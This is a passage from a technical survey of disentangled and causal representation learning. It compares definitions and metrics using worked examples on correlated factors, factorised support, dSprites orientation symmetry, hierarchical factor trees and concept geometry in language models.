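where the matrix A records how strongly each variable affects each other one. With two variables and a single arrow of strength 6, this gives z₁ = ε₁ and z₂ = 6ε₁ + ε₂. A further layer passes changes along the arrows, so that moving the light moves the shadow, while changing the shadow leaves the light where it was. The model can even draw a pendulum and a light with no shadow. It needs labels for all four concepts during training. By the counterfactual test of Reddy and colleagues, a light coordinate that also moves the shadow would seem to be a fault, but in CausalVAE it is the intended behaviour.

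The same code can count as a success in one paper and a failure in another. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data* (2024) recovers the disturbances by predicting each layer of variables from those upstream and keeping the residuals. Ong, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders*, use the same subtraction as a counterexample. If s₁ = n₁ and s₂ = h(s₁) + n₂, an encoder can output z₁ = s₁ and z₂ = s₂ − h(s₁) = n₂. These outputs are independent and satisfy the training objective, but they omit the causal effect of s₁ on s₂. Ong and colleagues call this solution entangled, though their model tended not to converge to it in experiments.

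Variables seem the better choice for a code that people will read or use in several settings, because a disturbance has meaning only relative to a mechanism. If better nutrition raised average growth to 6.4 cm a year, the code for the same photograph of a five-year-old would have to change from +5 to +3, although the child had not changed. A code of variables would stay the same, and only the separate rule for height would need an update. Disturbances are more convenient for generating new examples, and a model that has learned the rules can convert either code into the other.

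### Parts defined by actions

In the methods described so far, an intervention changes a factor, but physicists often act on an object to reveal a property that stays the same. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on such actions. This definition covers properties that the criterion of independent control leaves out, such as the weight of a lamp, which people can feel by lifting the lamp but can't adjust.

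Suppose an object has mass m and charge q. One experiment measures the gravitational force on it, mg, and another measures the force on it in an electric field, qE. In an action-induced representation, each experiment has a subset of the code's coordinates that is enough to predict its result, and these subsets can overlap. The representation is minimal if every coordinate belongs to some subset, the coordinates can vary freely, and the coordinates for each experiment are an invertible, continuous function of its result. The last condition prevents an experiment's subset from containing more coordinates than its result can determine.

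If the permitted experiments are gravity alone, electricity alone and both in sequence, (m, q) and (m², 2q) are both minimal. The code (m, m + q) is not, because predicting the electric force, a single number, would take both coordinates. But (m, m + q) becomes minimal if the only permitted experiments are gravity alone and both forces together. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the code space, any two minimal representations agree, up to an invertible function, on the coordinates that a set of experiments has in common. In the second case, every minimal code must isolate mass because it belongs to both experiments, but can mix charge with mass because charge belongs only to the joint experiment.

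The researchers tested the idea with simulated trajectories of particles with mass m and charge q. One action was a collision with a heavier object, whose outcome depends only on m. The other was switching on an electric field, after which the path depends on the ratio q/m. The model learned the code (m, q/m) instead of (m, q). This is correct by the definition, because q/m alone predicts the outcome of the second action, while the code (m, q) would require both numbers. When the researchers added a strong magnetic field that affected both trajectories, predicting the outcome of either action required both coordinates, and each coordinate became a mixture of mass and charge.

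Under this definition, whether a code is disentangled depends on which distinctions a set of experiments can support. This is useful to a scientist who wants to know whether the apparatus can isolate charge. But adding a new instrument can change which code is disentangled, even if the objects in the dataset stay the same.

### Interventions that nobody can perform

One objection is that people cannot intervene on many of the factors they care about. No one can set a child's age, and Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, note that it may be impossible to intervene on attributes such as sex or race. One reply is that imagining the change is enough. Foot length and body height are strongly correlated, but people can easily picture a tall person with small feet, and Träuble and colleagues think a good model should be able to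 do the same. This reply works for foot length but is less convincing for sex or race, where it is unclear what else about the person should stay the same.

Another reply is that the learner does not have to perform the intervention, or even know what it was. In *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022) prove under mild assumptions that pairs of observations from before and after random, unknown interventions are enough to identify the causal variables and the graph. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (2026) also allows each intervention to affect an unknown set of variables and to change their distributions without fixing their values. It aims to recover only blocks of variables, which requires weaker conditions on the data. These results remove the need for labels, but something must still have changed the variables. Schölkopf and colleagues point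 out that the changes available to the learner determine which variables it can extract and how finely it can divide them.

A deeper problem is that the same event can count as different interventions. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, illustrate this with a dialogue. Sofia believes that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A also becomes 1. Sofia replies that Omar must have intervened on A as well, and accepts the experiment only when a later attempt leaves A unchanged. But any action that sets B to 5 and leaves A unchanged matches her prediction, even if B causes A. By this standard, no experiment can refute a causal model that fits the original data. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that any way of matching actions to interventions that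 satisfies four plausible requirements is circular in this way.

The same move would make any one-to-one code look disentangled. Take the mixing code (p₁ + h, p₁ − h), and suppose an action counts as an intervention on the first coordinate only if it leaves the second unchanged. This rules out sliding a figure, which changes both coordinates, but allows sliding it by 0.1 while raising its hue by 0.1, which changes only the first. The code therefore passes. To prevent this, one must decide which physical actions count as interventions on which factor before looking at the code. If sliding and repainting are the agreed actions, the mixing code fails. For children, someone would have to decide whether a year of growth is an intervention on age, on height or on both.

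## Where the definitions conflict when factors are correlated

Suppose a collection of pictures contains equal numbers of bananas and strawberries. Nine bananas in ten are yellow and the rest are red, while nine strawberries in ten are red and the rest are yellow. The ground-truth factors are shape S and colour C. The fruit comes from Almudévar and Ortega, who point out that even a perfect record of a banana's shape gives away its likely colour. Consider two codes for these pictures:

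- (S, C) copies both factors.
- (S, M) copies the shape and replaces the colour with the mismatch M, which is 1 if the colour is unusual for the shape and 0 otherwise.

Neither code loses information, because shape and mismatch together determine the colour. Repainting a banana changes only the second number in either code. Replacing a yellow banana with a yellow strawberry changes only the first number of (S, C), but it changes both numbers of (S, M), because yellow is normal for a banana and odd for a strawberry. Therefore, only (S, C) is modular.

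Requiring independent parts gives the opposite result. Knowing the shape reduces the uncertainty about colour from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the two parts of (S, C) share 0.53 bits. The parts of (S, M) share no information, because one fruit in ten is mismatched whatever its shape. If colour matched shape only half the time, both codes would have independent parts and the requirement would not distinguish them. When the factors are correlated, it favours (S, M), which is the wrong code. The mismatch is a simple version of the disturbance in the age and height example.

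### Scores that confuse correlation with entanglement

Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score, which is based on mutual information, gives (S, C) less than a perfect score. The first number carries 1 bit about shape and 0.53 bits about colour, so it scores 1 − 0.53² ≈ 0.72. The second number scores the same. In the other code, M has no score because it carries no information about either factor alone, and dropping it leaves 0.72 for that code too. Modularity is about which factors change a number, but the score measures what one could guess from the number, and when factors are correlated, one can guess something about a factor that does not change it.

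Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested several metrics on codes built directly from known factors, without training, so any wrong score was due to the metric. The mean correlation coefficient, a common measure of recovery, matches each code number with a factor and averages the correlations. It reached 0.97 for mixed codes when the factors were highly correlated. If two factors have a correlation of 0.9, a number made of 70 per cent of one and 30 per cent of the other has a correlation of 0.99 with the first. Eastwood and Williams's disentanglement score had the opposite problem and was too low for faithful codes. Correlation did not affect the accuracy of a linear regression from code to factors, but this measure cannot detect linear mixing.

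### Why an independent prior favours entangled codes

Träuble and colleagues proved that a model with a factorised prior, such as a standard VAE, can fit correlated data exactly only if its code is entangled. They define disentanglement by the Jacobian test. The argument has three steps:

1. In a disentangled code, each latent variable is an invertible function of one factor.
2. The prior draws the latent variables independently, so the factors in the generated images are independent too.
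3. The factors in the data are correlated, so the generated images cannot have the same distribution as the data.

An entangled code can avoid this problem. The proof assumes that some smooth, invertible map turns the true distribution of the factors into the prior. A model that uses this map fits the data perfectly, and its code is entangled because the map has to mix the factors.

The same reasoning applies to the fruit, although the theorem is about continuous factors. If a model has independent latent variables for shape and colour, red bananas make up a quarter of its pictures, compared with 5 per cent of the real ones. Its fit falls short of the best possible by 0.53 bits per picture, which is the mutual information between shape and colour. A model with latent variables for shape and mismatch gets all the proportions right.

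Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to see how much correlation between factors matters in practice. Most used one of six VAE methods, on versions of three image datasets in which one pair of factors was correlated. In the main version of Shapes3D, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. Each pair of factors received a score for, roughly, how heavily predictions of both factors relied on the same code numbers. With the strongest correlation, size and angle scored 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. Their score fell to 0.26 and then 0.13 as the correlation was weakened, and to 0.08 without any. The effect was much smaller on the other two datasets, where the correlated pair scored 0.17 against a median of 0.13 on one and 0.20 against 0.16 on the other.

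In a typical model trained on strongly correlated data, as in the mixing code, one latent variable changed size and angle together, along the trend, and another changed them against it. Standard scores for the whole code did not clearly rise or fall as the correlation grew, which the researchers partly attribute to averaging over many factors. The entanglement was fairly easy to reduce. Replacing the two mixed numbers with the predictions of a linear regression trained on 100 labelled images lowered the score for size and angle from 0.38 to 0.17. Using 10,000 labels lowered it only slightly more, to 0.15.

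These results cover the leading methods of 2021, and newer methods handle correlation better. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes a training objective that does not penalise correlation. It requires only that recombining parts of different codes by fixed rules still produces valid images. On Shapes3D, the method's score on Eastwood and Williams's measure fell only from 0.84 to 0.80 when three pairs of factors were strongly correlated.

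### Whether a code should include the correlation

An entangled code is not obviously a failure when factors are correlated. If tall people nearly always have large feet, a single number for size describes both height and foot size well. Träuble and colleagues give three reasons for separating the factors anyway. The correlation may not hold elsewhere, for instance if the training data covered one sex and a narrow range of ages. People may also want to generate or reason about unusual cases. And if one of the factors is a protected attribute such as sex, decisions based on a code that mixes it with another factor can be unfair. They found that this unfairness increased with the strength of the correlation.

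A model that includes the correlation can achieve a higher likelihood than one that assumes independent factors, and it can generate new examples in realistic proportions. Correlation also helps when measurements are poor, since a blurred yellow fruit is probably a banana. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol and colleagues, 2021) calculates the benefit and the drawback in a simple case, where a regression estimates two factors with a correlation of 0.8 from a noisy measurement of each.

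| Method | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Estimates forced to be independent | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Estimates independent given either true factor | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The ordinary regression estimates the first factor as 0.81 times its own measurement plus 0.14 times the other one. Using the other measurement gains one percentage point while the factors are correlated, but loses more than three once they no longer are. Forcing the estimates to be independent is far more harmful, even though the regression has labels for both factors. The correlation would help more if the measurements were noisier.

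Much of this dispute goes away if a model stores the correlation outside the encoder. It could encode each fruit as (S, C) and separately learn a prior in which shape and colour usually match. Such a model would generate fruit in the right proportions and could use colour to guess a blurred shape. If the proportions changed, only the prior would need updating, as with the separate rule for height. The theorem of Träuble and colleagues assumes a factorised prior, so it does not apply to this model.

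But Simon and colleagues point out that a model that can learn any prior can fit the data with almost any code, so a good fit is no reason to prefer (S, C) to (S, M). Choosing between them requires some criterion other than independence.

### Requiring only that every combination be possible

One replacement concerns the support of a distribution, which is the set of values with a non-zero probability. Wang and Jordan (2021), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, and Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, proposed independently that a code should have a factorised support:

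supp(z₁, …, z_k) = supp(z₁) × … × supp(z_k)

Every combination of the values that the parts can take individually must be possible, no matter how rarely it occurs. In an example from Roth and colleagues, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow can still stand on sand.

Wang and Jordan derive the condition from the causal graph of Suter and colleagues, in which factors may share hidden causes but do not affect each other. They also assume positivity, which means that no value of the hidden cause rules out any value of a factor. The hidden cause can then make a combination of factor values rare but not impossible.

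The measure of violations rescales each part of the code to run from 0 to 1, then takes the largest distance from any point in the resulting box to the nearest actual code. If position p₁ and hue h are uniform between 0 and 1, the code that copies them fills the box, so the distance is 0. The codes (p₁ + h, p₁ − h) fill only a diamond, leaving the corners empty, so the distance is 0.35.

For the fruit, all four combinations of shape and colour occur, so the faithful code (S, C) passes the new condition and is no longer penalised. But (S, M) also passes, as does every other code with independent parts, because independence implies a factorised support.

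Factorised support is not enough for continuous factors either. For example, an encoder can copy p₁ and h except within 0.4 of the square's centre, where it rotates points about the centre by an angle that shrinks smoothly to zero at the edge of that region. The codes still fill the square, but near the middle each number depends on both factors. Wang and Jordan's recovery theorem excludes this encoder by also requiring that if one code's coordinate depends on a coordinate of the other code anywhere, it does so everywhere. (They revised the theorem after other researchers found a counterexample.) *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) proves a related result for bounded factors, in which factorised support for every pair replaces the independence assumption in Comon's theorem. This result also needs assumptions that limit how far the code can distort the factors.

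Simon and colleagues combine full support with their requirement that different factors move the image in perpendicular directions. Their example is the position of a ball on a field, which one can describe by two straight axes or by distance and direction from a fixed point. Both descriptions meet the perpendicularity requirement, so the choice depends on full support. On a rectangular field, only the straight axes have it, because every combination of their coordinates is possible, while the ball can be very far from the centre only in the direction of a corner. In a wedge-shaped javelin sector, distance and direction would have full support instead. Both choices seem sensible, but they make the factors depend on where the data lie.

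In experiments with 720 models, adding the perpendicularity constraint greatly improved recovery of the factors, and it worked about as well for dependent factors as for independent ones. Correlation can inflate one of the two measures used, the mean correlation coefficient, but the other measure, which is zero only when the code recovers the factors, also improved. A further test suggests that independence alone does not explain the success of VAEs. Simon and colleagues gave a β-VAE a more flexible encoder distribution, which kept the pressure towards independence but removed an implicit pressure towards perpendicular effects. The model's score on Eastwood and Williams's measure fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on Shapes3D.

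Roth and colleagues turned factorised support into a training penalty. Checking all combinations of many factors would take too much data, so the penalty adds up the gaps for each pair of code numbers within a batch of images. They trained more than 20,000 models on three datasets, with up to three correlated pairs of factors or with one factor correlated with all the others, and tested them on uncorrelated images. They report improvements of up to 61 per cent in Eastwood and Williams's score, though some of their individual results show more. On Shapes3D with one factor correlated with all the others, adding the penalty to a β-VAE raised the score from 38.0 to 63.5 out of 100. On MPI3D, a dataset of robot arm photographs, the same change raised it only from 11.8 to 16.1. The penalty also helped without any correlation (from 70.7 to 91.2 on Shapes3D), so its benefit can't come only from tolerating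 correlated factors.

### Range and the energy of a code

Dorrell and colleagues reached a similar condition from their work on neurons with non-negative firing rates and limited energy. They give an exact test for when the cheapest linear code has at most one factor per neuron. Let s₁ and s₂ be two factors, shifted to have an average of zero and oriented so that each one's minimum is no farther from zero than its maximum. The cheapest code separates them if and only if, for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂,

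(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂ cov(s₁, s₂) > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

where the minima are over the data. Correlation enters through the covariance, while the minimum on the left depends on which extreme values occur together.

With shape and colour each written as −1 or 1, the fruit data have a covariance of 0.8. All four combinations occur, so the left side of the inequality exceeds the right by 2|w₁w₂| + 1.6w₁w₂, which is always positive. The optimal code therefore keeps shape and colour separate, as it would at any rate of matching below 100 per cent. If instead all bananas were yellow and one strawberry in five were yellow, there would be no red bananas, the inequality would fail for some weights, and the optimal code would mix the factors. Adding one red banana in a million would make the separate code optimal again.

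In nonlinear networks, Dorrell and colleagues compared several ways of making two factors dependent. Removing the corners of the range caused much more mixing than an equal amount of dependence that left the corners in place. Removing data from the middle did little harm. They found the same pattern when they trained the quantized-latent autoencoder of Hsu and colleagues on images.

The condition may also explain two conflicting recordings of grid cells. In one experiment, rewards rotated the cells' pattern, but the cells still encoded only location. In the other, the pattern warped towards the rewards. Location and reward were correlated in both, but only the second experiment kept the rewards in fixed places all day, which made some combinations of location and reward impossible. Dorrell and colleagues reproduced the difference in a simulated network. The network separated location from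 reward until every simulated room had fixed reward positions.

A millionth of the data could hardly have such an influence in practice. The theory assumes that the code preserves every data point perfectly, and Dorrell and colleagues acknowledge that a network allowed to make small errors ignores very rare points. The theory also predicts which code a certain kind of network will learn, which isn't necessarily the code that a definition should call disentangled.

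### Independence once the factor is known

Another way to repair the definition is to replace independence with conditional independence. The parts of (S, C) are dependent only because shape and colour are. Once the colour is known, the colour part gives no further information about shape. With M the result is different, because someone who knows that a fruit is yellow can use M to work out its shape. Funke and colleagues used this idea in their third regression. Almudévar and Ortega develop it into a definition with four properties. For a code part zⱼ that should represent factor yᵢ,

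- **factors-invariance** means that zⱼ gives no information about the other factors once yᵢ is known,
- **nuisances-invariance** means the same for irrelevant properties of the image, such as shadows,
- **representations-invariance** means that the rest of the code gives no information about yᵢ once zⱼ is known, and
- **explicitness** means that the image gives no information about yᵢ once the whole code is known.

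The first property corresponds to modularity and the third to compactness, but all four allow for correlated factors.

Almudévar and Ortega then reduce the list to two requirements. A part is minimal if it contains information only about its factor, so that I(zⱼ; x | yᵢ) = 0, and sufficient if it contains all the information the image has about that factor, so that I(yᵢ; x | zⱼ) = 0. They prove that sufficiency is equivalent to the last two properties together. Minimality implies the first two, but they do not imply it. For example, a part could record whether a shadow and another factor agree, which might reveal nothing about either one separately. Almudévar and Ortega regard this as a reason to measure minimality directly.

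The score for minimality is the share of the part's information that concerns its factor, I(zⱼ; yᵢ)/I(zⱼ; x). For sufficiency it is the share of the factor's information that the part captures, I(yᵢ; zⱼ)/I(yᵢ; x). Each part or factor counts with its best match, and the scores are averages. They give the right answer for the fruit:

| Test | (shape, colour) | (shape, mismatch) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent parts | no | yes |
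| Each part changes with one factor only | yes | no |
| Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score | 0.72 | undefined, or 0.72 without M |
| Factorised support | yes | yes |
| Minimality | 1 | 0.5 |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 0.77 |

Dorrell and colleagues use their own conditional score, based on the information a neuron carries about each factor when all the other factors are known. By this measure, the colour part of (S, C) carries 0.47 bits about colour and none about shape, while M carries 0.47 bits about each.

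Almudévar and Ortega tested their scores, minimality and sufficiency, on artificial codes for four factors with five values each. They varied the factors from independent to identical, and the code from a separate number for each factor to an even mixture of all four. The code with separate numbers should always score 1, but it did so at every level of dependence only on minimality and sufficiency. It scored below 1 on Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity and on two compactness scores when the factors were strongly dependent. When they added irrelevant noise to the code, only minimality fell. On trained encoders, minimality agreed with the interventional robustness score more consistently than the other measures did.

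They also expect the scores of a partly mixed code to rise as the factors become more dependent, which is harder to accept. Take the code (S, S), which stores the shape twice and ignores colour. Its minimality is always 1, but its sufficiency is 0.77 when 90 per cent of the fruit match, 0.96 when 99 per cent do, and 1 when they all do. The encoder is the same in each case. The rising score correctly describes what one can infer about this collection, but it is a flawed description of how the encoder treats its factors because it depends on how common each combination is.

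### Combinations that never occur

If every banana is yellow and every strawberry is red, the codes (S, C) and (S, S), where S is shape and C is colour, are identical for every picture. Both codes satisfy minimality and sufficiency but fail independence and factorised support, which a single number for shape would satisfy. Modularity cannot be tested directly, because the test requires two pictures that differ in one factor and match in the other, and no such pair exists.

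Joshi and colleagues give a less artificial example, an electrical circuit in which an engineer can measure temperature, resistance, current and voltage separately. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current determine voltage, so the four quantities have only two degrees of freedom. A code with temperature and current therefore loses no information, although it leaves out two of the factors. None of the scores they tested could reliably distinguish this harmless omission from a real loss of information.

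Advocates of factorised support disagree about which combinations of factors count as possible. Wang and Jordan consider photographs of animals in which no rabbit is ever in the sea, and conclude that "rabbit" and "sea" are entangled features. Simon and colleagues count altitude and temperature as separate because someone could heat a room on a mountain. By that reasoning, "rabbit" and "sea" are also separate, because someone could paint a rabbit in the sea. The disagreement arises because "possible" can refer to the dataset or to the world. The theorems apply only if the combinations are possible in the distribution that produced the data, so a heated room on a mountain doesn't meet the condition if all the temperatures come from outdoor weather stations.

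Continuous factors allow an intermediate case. Suppose that size and viewing angle both run from 0 to 1 but never differ by more than 0.3, so all the data lie in a band along the diagonal. The faithful code leaves two corners of its box empty, and its distance on Wang and Jordan's measure is 0.49. The code made of the sum and difference of the two factors is entangled, but its distance is only 0.14, so it scores better on factorised support.

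The correlated datasets of Roth and colleagues are close to this case. In their strongest setting, a combination of opposite extremes is about e⁻⁵⁰ times as likely as one on the diagonal, so it would never appear in a real sample. With three pairs of factors correlated this way, the score of the β-VAE with the support penalty fell from 91.2 to 47.9 on Shapes3D. This was still above the 37.1 it reached without the penalty, perhaps because the autoencoder itself tends to learn the faithful code, a tendency Roth and colleagues say they rely on.

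Yet size and angle can still be told apart easily within the band, because each can change a little while the other stays fixed. Träuble and colleagues trained models on pairs of images that differed in a single factor, while keeping the correlation intact. These models often reached a perfect disentanglement score, even with the strongest correlation. A band also meets the conditions on the range of factors under which Matthes and colleagues extend local separation to all settings, because it is one region without holes and fixing either factor leaves it in one piece. Definitions based on small changes in one factor therefore don't need the missing combinations of size and angle. They can't separate shape from colour in the perfectly matched fruit, where the two never change separately, unless someone adds an image that breaks the match, such as a red banana.

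## Hierarchical and conditional factors

A conditional factor has a value only when another factor takes a particular value. Breed of dog has no value for a cat, and length of beard has none for a clean-shaven man. This differs from a combination that is merely missing from a dataset, such as a red banana, which may never appear in the data but can still be described.

The definitions so far are flat, because they don't allow for a factor that has no value for some inputs. *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* (2023) describes the usual premise that a fixed list of independent factors generates every image and a disentangled code recovers each factor "in one and only one dimension". Even the definition by independence, which does not mention factors, assumes a code of fixed length in which every dimension has a value for every input. Sometimes a placeholder solves the problem,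 as when a shaved chin is given a beard length of zero, but a scale of dog breeds has no natural value for an image without a dog.

### Orientation in the dSprites images

dSprites, one of the most common test sets for disentanglement, contains a less obvious case. *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* (2022) describes the dataset's 737,280 images as showing a square, an ellipse or a heart at six sizes, 40 orientations and 32 × 32 positions. The orientation labels cover a full turn for every shape, but a square looks the same after a quarter turn, an ellipse after a half turn, and a heart only after a full turn.

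If neighbouring orientations are 9 degrees apart, each shape has 40 orientation labels, but an observer can distinguish 10 orientations of the square, 20 of the ellipse and all 40 of the heart. An image of a square fits four labels equally well, so it lacks 2 bits of the label's information. An image of an ellipse lacks 1 bit, and an image of a heart lacks none. On average, an image contains 4.32 of the label's 5.32 bits, so even a perfect encoder gets only 0.81 on a score that measures explicitness as a share of the label's information.

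*Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) identifies orientation as the hardest dSprites factor to encode. Overall scores can hide this difficulty. In *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026) trained a β-VAE on the full dataset and got high overall scores. When they evaluated the same code on orientation and scale alone, only one latent variable counted as active, so orientation had no coordinate of its own. The model in *Unsupervised Object Representation Learning using Translation and Rotation Group Equivariant VAE* (2022) predicts rotation explicitly and was accurate, but a plot of its predictions against the labels clearly showed each shape's symmetry.

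### What breaks

Three shapes and 40 orientations make 120 pairs but only 10 + 20 + 40 = 70 distinguishable figures, ignoring size and position. Since 70 is not a multiple of three, no list of orientations common to all three shapes could produce them. Gupta and colleagues describe such cases by starting with the product of the sets of factor values and gluing together all settings that give the same image. The result need not be a product. For example, hue on a colour wheel and size form a cylinder, but if the figure can shrink to nothing, all hues look alike at that end and the cylinder becomes a cone.

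One repair is to keep only orientations within a quarter turn, which leaves 184,320 images and gives each label its own image. Both *Equivariant Disentangled Transformation for Domain Generalization under Combination Shift* and *DSReg* (2026) do this. But a heart at 81 degrees looks very different from a heart at 0 degrees, while a square at 81 degrees is only 9 degrees short of looking the same as it does at 0. Another repair is to record orientation as a fraction of the turn after which the shape repeats. Every shape can then have every fraction, but turning a figure by 9 degrees adds 1/10 for a square, 1/20 for an ellipse and 1/40 for a heart, so the effect of a turn on the code now depends on shape.

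**The direct product of groups.** Let R turn a figure by 9 degrees, and let S change a square to an ellipse, an ellipse to a heart and a heart to a square. In a direct product, R and S would commute, so the order in which they are applied wouldn't matter. Turning a square ten times leaves its image unchanged, so applying S twice afterwards must give the same heart as applying S twice without turning the square. But if R and S commute, the result must also be that heart turned by 90 degrees, which looks different. So no such S can exist on the 70 figures. One could assume four hidden states behind each image of a square, but an encoder that receives only the image cannot determine which heart should follow, the same problem that arose with objects hidden behind a screen.

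The test for modularity checks the part of a code that represents breed by holding breed fixed and varying everything else. No picture of a cat has the same breed as a picture of a dog, so the test does not determine what the breed coordinate should be for cats. It could be zero, random noise or the length of the cat's fur. If "none" counts as a breed, zero passes the test and the other two fail, but whether to count it is a decision about the labels, not the encoder.

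Whether "none" counts as a breed also affects scores. Suppose that half the animals are cats, a quarter poodles and a quarter beagles, and that the coordinate is 0 for cats, −1 for poodles and 1 for beagles. If "none" is a breed, the coordinate carries 1.5 bits about breed and 1 bit about species, and Ridgeway and Mozer's formula gives it a score of 1 − 1²/1.5² ≈ 0.56. The score is 1 if it is calculated on dogs alone.

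### A tree of factors

In *Benchmarks, Algorithms, and Metrics for Hierarchical Disentanglement*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2021) replace the flat list of factors with a tree. They had medical data in mind, where some properties of patients with diabetes may vary only within one subtype of the disease. Each node is a group with any number of continuous variables and at most one categorical variable, whose values can lead to further groups. An input activates only the groups along its path through the tree.

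Their main image dataset, Spaceshapes, extends dSprites in this way:

```
horizontal position, vertical position, shape
  ├─ moon: phase
  ├─ star: sharpness of its shine
  └─ ship: angle, jet or no jet
       └─ jet: length
```

A moon has three continuous factors, and a ship with a jet has four. The other eight datasets, called Chopsticks, contain lines described by 64 numbers. Each line has a random slope, height or both, and a coin flip determines whether it is cut in two and its right half shifted. The process can repeat on the new piece, and each cut adds factors that uncut lines do not have.

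To score a code, Ross and Doshi-Velez first define a match between a factor V and a code variable Z that both always have values. Each must be a function of the other. They train one model to predict Z from V and another to predict V from Z, and take the geometric mean of the shares of variance explained:

R²(V ↔ Z) = √( R²(V → Z) · R²(Z → V) )

If V is uniform between −1 and 1 and Z = V², then V predicts Z perfectly, but Z explains none of the variance in V, so the score is 0. The overall score, R⁴, is the average of each factor's best match.

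For conditional factors, a factor may match several code variables if

1. each of them matches the factor wherever both are active,
2. no two of them are ever active for the same input, and
3. together they cover every input for which the factor has a value.

The resulting score, R⁴_c, ignores inputs for which a factor has no value, so placeholder values don't affect it. It also allows two changes to the tree. A code may "merge up" phase, shine and angle into one variable whose meaning depends on shape, or "push down" horizontal position into separate variables for moons, stars and ships. Ross and Doshi-Velez consider these codes almost equivalent for a user and leave open which arrangement is most natural.

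A tree can describe dSprites by giving each shape its own orientation variable with its own range. Within each branch, the factors again form a product. But the score does not determine whether turning a square and turning a heart are the same kind of change, because it also allows one merged variable. The tree also allows only one categorical variable per group, so for a face with an optional beard and optional glasses, one choice must be nested under the other. If the beard comes first, beard length appears once, but the choice of glasses appears twice, once for bearded faces and once for shaven ones.

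Ross and Doshi-Velez's method first infers the tree by finding regions of the data with different numbers of dimensions, then trains an autoencoder to fit it. The first step recovered the right tree, apart from merging and pushing, on eight of the nine datasets, and usually about 12 of 14 nodes on the ninth. The autoencoder's R⁴_c score was almost perfect on six datasets and higher than that of every flat method on all nine.

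A comparison on one Chopsticks dataset, with the correct tree supplied, bears on the definition by independence. Penalizing total correlation over all the data did not appear to help, but when the penalty compared variables only where they were active, the model scored close to one trained with the true factors. The second penalty still assumes that continuous factors are independent once the categories are known.

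The choice of score also affects how disentangled a model appears. On Spaceshapes, a β-TCVAE scored 0.47 on R⁴ and 0.69 on R⁴_c, because one latent variable encoded both the phase of moons and the shine of stars. By the flat standard, this variable mixes two factors, even though no image has both.

Another argument for conditional factors is that they can shorten the code. Suppose that seven-eighths of a dataset varies in one dimension and the rest in eight, and that each number takes 32 bits. A flat code needs 256 bits per example, while a conditional code needs an average of 61, including one bit to record which kind of example it is.

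### Independence between groups

Esmaeili, Bozkurt and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Disentangled Representations*, keep every variable active but arrange the variables in groups. The total correlation of a code then splits into two parts, the dependence between groups and the dependence within them:

TC(z) = TC(z₁, …, z_k) + Σ_d TC(z_d)

where z_d is a whole group. Suppose that a figure has four equally common orientations, stored as a sine and a cosine, and an independent hue. Each of the two orientation numbers has an entropy of 1.5 bits, but together they have only 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit. All of it lies within the orientation group. An ordinary penalty on total correlation discourages this code, although the code separates orientation from hue perfectly.

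Esmaeili and colleagues weight the two parts of the penalty separately, with β for dependence between groups and γ for dependence within them. If the weights are equal, the penalty is essentially that of FactorVAE and the β-TCVAE. In an experiment with photographs of celebrities, they used β = 5 and γ = 3, so they still discouraged dependence within groups, but less strongly than between them.

Grouping suits factors that need several numbers, but it does not solve the problem of conditional factors. With species in one group and breed in another, the breed group still needs a value for cats. In the example with poodles and beagles, that value reveals the species and adds 1 bit of dependence between the groups, which the larger weight penalises.

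### Orthogonal directions for broader and narrower concepts

Language has conditional factors on a much larger scale, since every word for a dog also names a mammal and an animal. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) propose that language models represent a broad concept and the refinement that narrows it in orthogonal directions.

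A language model chooses its next word by comparing its final internal state, a vector ℓ, with a fixed output vector g(y) for each word y. The probability of y is proportional to exp(ℓ · g(y)). Park and colleagues say that a vector represents "animal" if adding it to ℓ makes animal words more likely without changing the odds between different animals, or any concept that can vary freely alongside "animal". Every animal word must then have the same product with the animal vector. Under their assumptions, it follows that

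ℓ_animal ⊥ ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal

In a two-dimensional example, the animal vector is (1, 0), the mammal vector is (1, 1) and the bird vector is (1, −1). Words for mammals and birds lie at the ends of their concept vectors, and words for plants lie at (0, 0). The refinement from animal to mammal is the difference between their vectors, (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the animal vector. Plants have a value of zero in this direction, which serves as a placeholder because the distinction between mammals and birds does not apply to them.

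The definition requires that changing a broader concept leave narrower ones unchanged, but not the reverse. Suppose the model starts with equal probabilities for one mammal word, one bird word and one plant word. Adding (1, 0) leaves the odds of mammal against bird unchanged. Adding (0, 1) multiplies the mammal's weight by 2.72 and the bird's by 0.37, which raises the total probability of an animal from 67 to 76 per cent.

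Park and colleagues tested the prediction in Gemma-2B on 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The cosine between each parent vector and its child's refinement was close to 0, as predicted, and was far from 0 when they substituted a random parent. LLaMA-3-8B gave similar results. Adding the direction from plant to animal shifted the log-odds between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, but shifted the log-odds between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06.

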